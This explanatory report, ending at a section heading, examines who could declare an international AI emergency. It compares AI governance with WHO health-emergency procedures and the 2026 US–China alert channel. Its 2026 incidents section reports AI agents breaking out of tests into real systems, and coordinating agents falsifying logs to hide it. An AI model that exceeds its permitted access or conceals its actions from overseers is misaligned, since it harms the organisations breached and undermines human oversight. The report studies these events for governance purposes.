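# Who Could Declare an International AI Emergency

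## What an international emergency declaration does, and who could make one for AI today

An international emergency declaration is a formal finding, by a body with the authority to make it, that an emergency exists and concerns more than one country. It changes what others may, should or must do. The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) makes such findings about disease outbreaks, and the United Nations Security Council makes them about threats to peace. But when an AI system is causing harm in several countries at once, nobody has the task of deciding whether this is an international emergency, and there is no rule for what would happen next.

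In December 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI, discovered that it would undress real people in photographs they uploaded. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 of these images an hour, according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). Some of the images showed minors. Governments reacted within days. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, Britain's communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, French authorities raided the Paris offices of the social network X, and Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images or face legal action. According to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, none of these authorities could act on behalf of the others, and xAI responded by blocking the images only in places where they were illegal.

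### Notification, declaration and activation

Notification means telling other states, or an international body, that something has happened. It involves no finding about how serious the event is, and the recipients are free to decide whether and how to respond.

A declaration is a finding by someone in authority that other people have to act on. When a head teacher declares a school closed for snow, teachers stay at home and parents have to find childcare, including parents who think the snow isn't serious.

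Activation is the start of an agreed response, such as sending experts, data or supplies. It can follow a declaration but does not need one. Similarly, a fire engine leaves the station after a phone call, before anyone has confirmed that there is a fire.

Most of the law on AI emergencies so far concerns reporting. California, New York and the European Union (EU) now require companies to report certain AI incidents, but The Future Society, a policy organisation that works on AI, comments that "reporting is not response". The company reports to an authority at home, and other countries learn of the incident only if that authority tells them. The alert channel between the United States and China, which the United States announced in September 2026, allows the two states to notify each other but gives neither the power to declare an emergency.

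A declaration can have several effects, and few declarations have all of them:

- It focuses attention. Officials who were waiting for someone else to move now have a reason to move themselves.
- It releases money, if the rules of a fund or a budget law make payment depend on the finding.
- It carries recommended measures. The WHO Director-General issues recommendations along with a declaration, and states remain free to disregard them.
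- It binds states. The Security Council can do this under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the part that deals with threats to peace.
- It switches on powers prepared beforehand. A national law can provide that, once a named outside body has made a stated finding, a minister may close a border or a regulator may take a product off the market.

Every effect in this list except attention depends on a separate instrument: a fund's rules, a treaty or a statute. The UN Secretary-General or the host of an AI summit could call an AI event an international emergency tomorrow, but this would only draw attention. AI has no body whose findings others have agreed in advance to act on.

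### Incident, emergency and crisis

A body that declares emergencies needs to be able to recognise them. In a May 2025 explainer for The Future Society, M. L. M. Nguyen distinguished AI incidents, emergencies and crises and, according to Gomez and colleagues' summary, proposed making crisis preparation an aim of governance. No treaty defines the three terms, but the following definitions are enough for comparing institutions. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. An AI emergency is an incident, or a series of related incidents, that needs urgent action across borders. A crisis is a disruption across a whole society that ordinary institutions can no longer cope with, and it can result from a badly handled emergency. A body should therefore declare an emergency before it becomes a crisis.

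Even "incident", the mildest of the three terms, has no agreed definition. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, looked for common ground in its 2023 *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition*, which called for a definition both precise and adaptable. Two years later, 36 experts from 12 countries met in London and still found the boundaries unclear. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), which records their discussion, describes how definitions differ. Some cover only proven harm, while others include near misses. Some exclude deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended, and there is no agreement on whether slow, diffuse effects such as mass job losses count as incidents.

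These differences determine which real cases count. Grok did what its users asked, so a definition limited to malfunctions would exclude the Grok case. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would include it, because its slides *AI incident response sketching problem space* propose one category for attacks on AI systems and another for harm from their misuse or malfunction.

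Gomez and colleagues come closest to a test for when an incident becomes an emergency. Their flowchart applies eight criteria and has three possible results: "escalate", when an incident requires international coordination; "alert", when sharing information or offering support is enough; and "discard". Three kinds of event escalate at once, whether or not harm has followed: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights (the numerical values that make up the trained system), and a developer's loss of control over its own model. Other events escalate when the harm reaches the top two levels of a five-level severity scale and no country can contain it alone. The researchers ran ten incidents through the flowchart. Five escalated, two produced an alert and three were discarded. The Grok images escalated only because one criterion lets assessors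 add up many smaller harms with a common cause. Ten cases is a small sample, and the researchers note that other assessors might have judged some of them differently.

Their results show two ways in which a trigger, the written condition for acting, can fail. First, it can come too late. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, the theft of model weights becomes a reportable incident only after death, injury or property damage, when the chance to intervene may have passed. WHO rules avoid this delay for a few diseases. For example, a state must report even a single case of smallpox. Second, a trigger can fail when harm is continuous and has no clear start. OpenAI has disclosed that roughly 500,000 people who use ChatGPT in a given week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Such harm crosses borders every day, so a trigger based on cross-border harm would either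 stay on permanently or never count it. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal change in the rate or severity of the harm. That seems right for emergencies in general, but it requires a baseline, and the companies hold most of the data for one.

### Who governs AI, and what each may do in a crisis

Routine rules for AI come from many overlapping institutions, each with its own members and purposes and none with authority over the others. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls such a collection a "regime complex". A plainer name is dispersed governance.

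National and regional laws have the most force. The EU's AI Act is the broadest, and California and New York have laws aimed at the developers of the most capable models. Under these and older laws on online safety or crime, an authority can demand information, investigate, fine or ban, but only within its own borders. Preparation for emergencies varies a good deal between countries. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. According to The Future Society, no US federal plan covers a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses readiness partly by whether an emergency plan covers AI, whether agencies have explicit arrangements for working together, and whether they have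 held an exercise with an AI scenario since 2024. A country could meet all of these criteria without having anyone to contact in another country.

Companies write safety policies for their own models. Many of these policies contain "if-then commitments", under which the company takes certain precautions if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that the thresholds differ between developers and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. In a crisis, a developer can act faster than anyone else by switching off its own service, but it cannot switch off a competitor's model or copies that have left its control. Developers are also usually the first to see a hazard, but Gomez and colleagues observe that they have the least institutional incentive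 to report it.

Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, India, Canada and the EU all have a government AI institute, several of which began as "AI safety institutes". These technical bodies test models for dangerous capabilities, often before release. In the United States, NIST and its AI centre have the job of adding AI to the standards and equipment of incident-response teams. The equipment is to include "fly-away kits" that a team can take to the scene. In a crisis, an institute could examine the model, advise its government and compare findings with its counterparts through an international network, but members of that network cannot give each other orders.

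Governments have met at AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and later in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. They use the summit declarations to state shared intentions, not to determine that an emergency exists. Governments at the first summit also commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety. No summit has created an office that can make decisions between meetings.

UN bodies make recommendations on AI, assess it and convene governments to discuss it. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. Neither the panel nor the dialogue has an operational role in an emergency.

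None of these laws, policies or bodies includes a mandate to declare an international AI emergency. Some older institutions could still act on part of the problem. The Security Council could find that an AI event threatens peace, and the WHO Director-General could declare a health emergency over an outbreak that someone had used AI to cause. Members of the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, have a network of police contacts on duty at all hours. In each case, the event must first qualify as something other than an AI emergency. Just Security makes the same point about Grok, writing that channels for a rapid joint response exist only where the harm happens to fit an existing category.

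### One emergency function, or a dispersed response

Carnegie Endowment points out that dispersed rules let different institutions work on different problems at the same time, let governments choose a small group or a universal one as the subject requires, and don't make anyone wait for a treaty. It also lists drawbacks, including gaps, duplication and the lack of a coordinator. The case for one central emergency function, with routine rules left where they are, is that these drawbacks do far more harm in an emergency. Different reporting forms from two regulators are a nuisance in an ordinary year, but if two governments each assume the other is dealing with a spreading AI system, they may lose the hours in which they could have stopped it.

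Research on crises lends this some support. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, examines how a crisis could lead to global coordination. According to the paper, authority tends to concentrate temporarily when a crisis breaks. Decisions come fast if others accept that authority as legitimate, but responses fragment or stall if they contest it. Crises speed up the use of existing mandates and procedures but rarely create new ones, which is a reason to settle who has authority before a crisis begins.

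The argument is stronger for loss of control, where an AI system operates outside anyone's control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for comprehensive response protocols, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) explains why national protocols would fall short. Copies of such a system would almost certainly run in several countries, and no state could deal with a major incident without getting the others' cooperation or violating their sovereignty.

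Others also think the response should be dispersed. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, by a writer with five years in emergency humanitarian work, treats deciding when an AI incident has become an international emergency as more an institutional problem than a technical one. An article quoted in Naked Capitalism's *AI and Systemic Risk* (2025) asks who should decide and answers that governments should plan in advance but don't need complicated new institutions. Just Security proposes a standing network of the existing AI institutes, with China included, whose members would have to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI harm crosses a border. Such a network would be quicker to set up than a new agency. It would also have no single office for a powerful state to capture or block, and one official's mistake would not become every member's.

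Each side of the argument can cite the Grok case. Governments recognised the problem without a declaration, and a declaration alone would have given Ofcom no power outside Britain. But a declaration that activated prepared powers in forty countries on the same day could have made a difference. The network proposal also has a gap. Almost any harm from a widely used AI system crosses a border, so the members would need someone to decide which cases were urgent, which is much of what a declaring body does.

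A pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues listed things a government might need to do in an AI disaster and rated them against a library of scenarios. International joint action and the mobilisation of institutions ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. But they judged that mobilisation would decide the outcome in only 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing a system already in use. The researchers treat the ranking as tentative because they rated just 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. If a larger study confirms these results, coordination will be useful in nearly every scenario but seldom enough, and a declaration will be valuable mostly for the containment powers that governments have attached to it.

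### Four questions for every case

Other fields have had decades to try out answers. Four questions make their experience comparable.

1. Who decides, and by what rule? The decision may belong to one official, a committee, a vote of states or the affected country alone. The rule matters as much as the person, because a vague criterion leaves the decider free and a strict one may not fit an event that nobody foresaw.
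2. How quickly? The time from the event to the first notification often depends on the state or company with something to hide. The time from notification to declaration depends on the deciding body. A single figure for "response time" mixes the two.
3. With what consequences? Here the list of effects above applies, along with a check on whether states did what the declaration recommended or required.
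4. How did politics enter? Politicization means that the interests of states or officials, and not the stated criteria, shaped a decision to declare, delay or refuse. It is the hardest of the four to establish, since a cautious official and a compliant one can both decide to wait another week, and the records of their deliberations are often secret.

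## The AI incidents of 2026 and the US–China alert channel

Several times in 2026, AI agents, which use software and the internet with little step-by-step direction, broke into outsiders' computer systems during training or testing by the companies that built them. The companies did not intend the break-ins, and some were slow to notice them. In one case, an agent entered a government's system, and that government heard about it twelve weeks later.

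### The July intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. From 11 to 13 July, agents built with OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably carried it out only on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, and then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

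On 26 August, OpenAI and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published fuller accounts. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

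That explanation became public 46 days after the attack began. In the first week, an outside investigator would have seen a large coordinated intrusion and unreliable records, with no known culprit. If the target had been a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have had to decide how to react with only that evidence.

### The Medicare portal and the other breaches

On 18 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Medicare is the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise and that it had no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI learned of the intrusion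 in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

The delay had two parts. For at least six weeks, OpenAI did not know what its model had done, and better monitoring might have shortened that period. Then, for between ten and forty days, OpenAI knew but had not yet told the government. A duty to notify within a fixed time could have shortened the second part, but better monitoring would not have.

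Other developers reported similar incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, and Meta and Google also disclosed breaches during tests. OpenAI's agents had meanwhile reached several US government websites. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* counts these as break-ins, while the Associated Press wrote that the agents had "probed" the sites.

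The table shows the number of days from the start of each event. It gives a range where only the month is known and a dash where a date is missing.

| Event | Start | Developer discovered it | Victim or government knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI agents) | 11 July | 9 days | 5 days or fewer, without OpenAI's help | 5 days; full reports after 46 |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI model) | 18 June | 44–74 days | 84 days | 84 days or more |
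| Earliest of the three breaches Anthropic disclosed in July | April | – | – | 91–120 days |

The Hugging Face case was the quickest because the victim noticed the attack and chose to publish. Gomez and colleagues expected developers to notice hazards first, but here the victim noticed before the developer did. In the Medicare portal case, Australia depended on OpenAI to find and report the intrusion, and waited almost three months. Three cases are too few for an average, and they include only intrusions that somebody eventually found.

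### What companies decided, and what governments did

No public body was responsible for judging how serious the July attack was, so OpenAI made most of the decisions that followed. It decided how to contain the agents and when training could safely continue. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September it paused most work on its most capable models, hours after disclosing that its agents had probed US government sites. Anthropic also stopped some tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. These steps were costly, but nobody outside the companies could order them, extend them or check that they were enough.

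Companies also controlled much of the information. OpenAI decided when Australia would hear about the Medicare portal. METR and Redwood gave the public an outside view of the July attack, but outside investigators without the legal power to demand records, which aviation accident investigators usually have, can examine only what a company agrees to show them.

Once it was clear in July that agents could escape a test and attack a real organisation, someone needed to ask every major developer to check whether its own agents had done the same, but this was nobody's job. A public body with the power to demand these checks might have uncovered the June intrusion in July. Instead, each company searched its own records and disclosed what it found on its own schedule.

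Governments mostly responded after the incidents. Australia announced that an OpenAI agent had breached its portal. In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and on 23 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but his administration did propose a way of warning China.

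### The September agreement

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the two sides kept export controls on computer chips out of the proposal and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. The system would cover AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). This loose criterion is the closest the negotiations have come to defining a trigger.

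Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. At 11.29 pm Washington time that night, the White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list the next day, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and said they had agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

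The two texts differ in small ways that could matter later:

- The name. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese ministry wrote "AI" in both places.
- The terminology. According to the White House text, as reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The ministry did not mention this among its eight items.
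- The date. The White House expected the next exchange "by" November 2026, the ministry "in" November.

The difference in name could matter, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while researchers usually reserve the word for systems far more capable than people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not superintelligent in that sense, so an official who did not want to send an alert could argue that the July attack was not an "SI incident". A written definition would settle the question, but the White House referred only to "applicable emerging technologies".

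The Chinese ministry also announced that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". This arrangement is separate from the AI alert channel, but an AI-driven intrusion into a military network could be reported through either one, or through both with different explanations.

Reactions were cautious. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups because they might stop disputes from escalating. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought the results might already be close to the most that US–China relations allow. He argued that any cooperation is difficult because the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

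### From Bessent's speech to the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. He warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries.

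According to EconoTimes, Bessent said the channel should let either government swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. This wording suits the July attack, where a known American company ran the agents, but it works less well for a model that anyone can download. If criminals in a third country used a Chinese open model to attack an American hospital, it is unclear whether China would have to notify the United States, or whether it would even know about the attack. China's summary of the September agreement did not list the testing and human-control work that Bessent described.

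The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Xi had greeted Trump at the airport, which Chinese leaders rarely do for visitors, but Washington had tightened its chip restrictions only days before and Beijing was threatening countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that, according to the Chinese account of the talks, both sides promised more cooperation on AI. The United States had not yet published its own account.

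The two leaders took different positions in public, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that Trump told the APEC meeting that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

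An alert channel is compatible with both positions, since it regulates nobody and leaves each government free to do nothing. An international body that could declare an AI emergency would be harder to reconcile with them, particularly if a declaration required states to restrict a model. Trump's words at Shenzhen suggest that the United States would currently refuse to join such a body. Xi's remarks do not show that China would accept one either, because he spoke of coordination between two countries, not of an authority above them.

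A day later, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote of human control in general terms and mentioned no particular limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower agreement in Lima in November 2024 that humans, not AI, would decide on any use of nuclear weapons, GZERO Media reported. The agreement Bessent described would cover far more operations, but it remains one side's account of the talks until both governments put it in writing.

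By early December, neither government had published rules for the alert channel. The next opportunity to do so is the G20 summit in Miami that month, where Trump and Xi may meet for the fourth time in 2026.

### What is still unpublished

Without a published trigger, nobody outside the two governments can tell which incidents would lead to a warning. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) raised this problem the day after the summit, and it remained unresolved when the leaders met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

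Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different possible triggers for a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Under that test, the Medicare portal incident would have required a warning if the portal had been Chinese. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The portal incident would not have met that test, since OpenAI found no sign of access to patient records.

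Triolo's trigger seems better for preventing misunderstandings. A government that discovers an intruder in its network wants to know whether this is an attack before the damage is done. But agents now use the internet constantly, and a rule that covered every unauthorised access could produce more alerts than anyone would read. A workable rule might cover any unauthorised access to government systems or critical infrastructure, and cover other targets only when the harm exceeds some level.

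There is also no public information about staffing. Triolo thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that news of an incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons should reach the leaders quickly. Together, these views suggest two levels, with specialists handling most messages and a fast route to the leaders for the most serious ones. A line only to the president's office would probably go unused after an incident like the one at the Medicare portal, and a line between technicians might be too slow to stop a military response.

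The governments also haven't explained what should happen after an alert. The sender might have to stop the system, preserve its records or answer questions, and the recipient might have to hold off retaliating while it checks. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article quoted by The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche called a hotline a step in the right direction, but said it was unclear how Washington or Beijing would persuade the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". An attacker would also send a message saying "this was an accident". Logs, a list of affected addresses or a visible shutdown of the agents would be more convincing than a message alone, but they could reveal how the model works and what it can do. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect such information.

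A government has to know about an incident before it can alert another country. Triolo pointed out that each country would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. In the Medicare case, for example, even with a perfect alert channel to Canberra, the US government could not have passed on a warning from OpenAI before August, because OpenAI did not know about the incident until then.

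### The hotline and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Many commentators compare the new channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up that hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive. Despite its nickname, it was a teleprinter link. The agreement listed no events that either side had to report, so leaders used the hotline when they saw fit. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and President Johnson sent aircraft towards it. He used the hotline to tell Moscow why, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake the flights for an intervention in the war.

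This is close to what Washington would want to tell Beijing about a runaway agent. But the president had sent those aircraft himself and knew where they were going. The government may have to ask a company what its AI agents are doing, and the company may not know.

A 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accident or unexplained incident that might lead to the detonation of one of their nuclear weapons. The side that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. As far as is publicly known, the AI channel has neither a defined trigger for notification nor an obligation to act.

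The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988 under a 1987 agreement. Their work was more routine than the hotline's. Staff were on duty around the clock and sent notifications required by arms control agreements, including at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. Because messages passed regularly, each side knew that the equipment worked and what a normal message looked like. The two governments could gain the same familiarity with an AI channel by exchanging reports of minor incidents and test results instead of waiting for a catastrophe. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, whom VOA also interviewed, suggested a similar first step, in which the two countries would discuss how each sees the risks.

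An alert channel is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. If the two governments have no duty to reply on the AI channel, a call could go unanswered during an incident, when silence would look like confirmation of an attack.

### What a two-party warning can do, and what it cannot

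A warning doesn't require a finding, so the sender can share what it knows within minutes and correct it later. A warning can also stay private. A government may be willing to tell a rival that one of its companies has lost track of some AI agents, but not if the admission would quickly become public. In a confrontation between nuclear powers, this speed and privacy may matter more than anything a public declaration could offer.

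The US–China channel carries warnings only between the two governments. If they told no one else, other countries could remain exposed to an attack that both already knew about. The channel would have done nothing for Australia in June, or for the organisations that Anthropic's models breached. It gives nobody the power to make a company shut down a model, search its records or help a victim. Either government might also withhold a warning to protect a company or a military secret.

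A declaration could reach every country, companies and the public at once, and trigger any national powers that governments had tied to it in advance. The declaring body might also act on information from a victim such as Hugging Face, without waiting for the developer's government. But a declaration takes time, because someone has to weigh incomplete evidence against written criteria. Publicly naming a country's company could also provoke a confrontation that a private message might have avoided.

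The two could work in sequence for an event like the July attack. Within hours, the developer's government would warn any country whose systems were at risk, and an authorised body would then decide whether other countries needed to act. But the first step depends on the developer knowing what its agents are doing, and in July OpenAI took nine days to find out.

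## How the World Health Organization declares a global health emergency

In outbreaks, as in the AI incidents of 2026, the people closest to an event learn of it first and may have reasons to keep quiet. The International Health Regulations therefore require states to report certain events quickly and let the WHO act on reports from other sources. They also give one official, the WHO Director-General, the power to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). States agreed on this system in 2005 and revised it on 1 June 2024 at the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the WHO's members. The Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) contains the revised text.

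### From the first cases to a notification

Every state must have a national focal point, an office that the WHO can reach at any hour. When a hospital or district reports an urgent event, the national authorities should be able to assess it within 48 hours. They do this with a "decision instrument" in Annex 2 of the Regulations, which sorts events into three groups:

- Smallpox, polio, SARS and human influenza of a new subtype. The state must notify the WHO of even a single case.
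- Other diseases known to spread dangerously, such as cholera and Ebola. The state must work through four questions.
- Any other event that might be of international concern, including one with an unknown cause. The same four questions apply. The revised text singles out clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause.

A state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event if the event meets at least two of four criteria: its public health impact is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it poses a significant risk of international spread, and it poses a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade.

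Suppose nine people in a port city develop severe pneumonia within ten days, and tests for the usual causes are negative. Two of the patients are nurses. The first patient came back from abroad three weeks ago, and the city is hosting an international trade fair.

| Question | Relevant facts | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | Nine cases may be few for a large city, but illness among health staff points to a high potential impact | Yes |
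| Unusual or unexpected? | The cause is unknown | Yes |
| Risk of international spread? | The disease is spreading locally, and one patient travelled abroad within the past month | Yes |
| Risk of travel or trade restrictions? | The outbreak coincides with an international gathering | Yes |

The country must notify the WHO once the second answer is yes, even if nobody yet knows what the disease is. If the hospital's report reaches the capital on Monday morning, the WHO should hear by Thursday morning. But this timetable begins only when somebody recognises the cluster and reports it, and doctors might treat nine cases of pneumonia for weeks without connecting them.

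Nine cases of salmonella after a wedding would probably not produce a yes to any of the four questions. If the suspect fish came from a cannery that exports, the answer to the fourth question, about the risk of travel or trade restrictions, would become yes, and a second yes would require the country to notify the WHO. Enquiries from foreign officials or the international media also count towards the fourth question. The threshold is deliberately low because a notification only brings an event to the WHO's attention.

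### When a government stays silent

A government that notifies the WHO risks losing tourists and export orders. The Regulations offer some protection by generally barring the WHO from passing the notification on to other states until one of a few listed conditions is met, such as a PHEIC, confirmed international spread or evidence that control measures are likely to fail. A government without enough information to answer the four questions can also consult the WHO in confidence.

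The WHO may use reports from other sources without waiting for the affected state's government. In practice, these sources include doctors, laboratories and the press. Other states must also tell the WHO, as far as practicable, within 24 hours of finding evidence of imported or exported cases. Before acting on an unofficial report, the WHO has to ask the affected state to verify it. The state then has 24 hours to reply and to provide whatever public health information it has.

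The WHO must also offer to help assess the risk. If the government declines and the risk is large enough, the WHO should share what it knows with other states, so a government can't count on keeping an outbreak secret. It can still keep outsiders away from the patients and laboratory samples, because the WHO cannot send investigators into a country without that country's agreement.

### The Director-General's decision

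A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is an "extraordinary event" that poses a health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. Under Article 12 of the International Health Regulations, the WHO Director-General decides whether an event meets this definition.

If the Director-General thinks an event is a public health emergency of international concern, he or she must first consult the affected state. If the two agree, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee, a panel of outside experts, what to recommend. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the committee also considers whether there is an emergency. The Director-General then decides, and the affected state cannot veto the decision.

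The Director-General chooses the committee's members for each event from a standing roster, on which every state may have one expert. At least one member should be an expert nominated by an affected state. The committee elects its chair and can meet by video. The affected state may present its case but can't delay the meeting to prepare it. Afterwards, the Director-General must send all states the decision, the committee's views and the names of its members.

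The Director-General must consider the committee's advice, information from the affected state, the Annex 2 instrument, the scientific evidence, and the risks of harm to health, international spread and interference with international traffic. The Regulations do not assign weights to these factors or set a deadline for the decision. The 48-hour limit applies only to the attempt to reach agreement with the affected state, so a Director-General who wants more evidence can wait.

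### Why one official, and the objections

A single official can decide within a day, whereas the Health Assembly normally meets once a year. Governments voting on a trading partner's outbreak would also consider more than the medical evidence, and requiring the affected state's consent would give a veto to the government with the most to lose. Expert advice gives the official's decision a scientific basis that states can examine. The drafters also had in mind the SARS outbreak of 2003, when the WHO issued travel advice without a clear legal procedure for doing so.

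The committee is a fairly weak check on the Director-General, who selects its members, sets its agenda, can propose the recommendations it discusses and can reject its advice. The Director-General also depends on governments for election, money and access to outbreaks, so giving one office the decision does not remove politics from it.

A second objection is that the criteria are too open to interpretation. The word "extraordinary", for example, could describe almost any outbreak serious enough to reach the committee. *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic* (Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein, 2025) analysed 101 statements from Emergency Committees and called for a standard interpretation of the criteria and for clearer, more transparent communication. In its 2024 resolution, the World Health Assembly asked the Director-General to develop a risk assessment approach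 for these decisions, in consultation with states. A published method would make it easier to see when a Director-General had departed from it.

The first Trump administration blamed the WHO for sounding the alarm too slowly, according to Devex's *Will new global health rules help make the world safer*. Because one person decides whether to declare an emergency, the speed of a declaration depends on how quickly that person is willing to act.

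### Temporary recommendations

After declaring a PHEIC, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations under Article 15, again after hearing the committee. Article 18 lists possible measures. For travellers, these range from no specific measures to medical examinations, contact tracing, quarantine and refusal of entry. For cargo, they include checking where goods have been and physically inspecting them. The Director-General must consider measures that restrict traffic and trade no more than reasonably available alternatives would. In the port city, the first recommendations might be to trace the patients' contacts and screen departing travellers.

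The recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them, for up to three months at a time. The Director-General must get the committee's views before each renewal, so the experts regularly review the evidence. The recommendations cannot continue beyond the second Health Assembly after the declaration. Because the Assembly usually meets in May, recommendations could last until May 2028 if the PHEIC was declared in January 2027, or until May 2029 if it was declared in June 2027. For longer-lasting risks, the WHO can issue standing recommendations, which go through a different committee and then to the Assembly.

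The declaration has no expiry date. It lasts until the Director-General, after consulting the affected states and the committee, finds that the event no longer meets the definition.

### What states must do, and what they may do anyway

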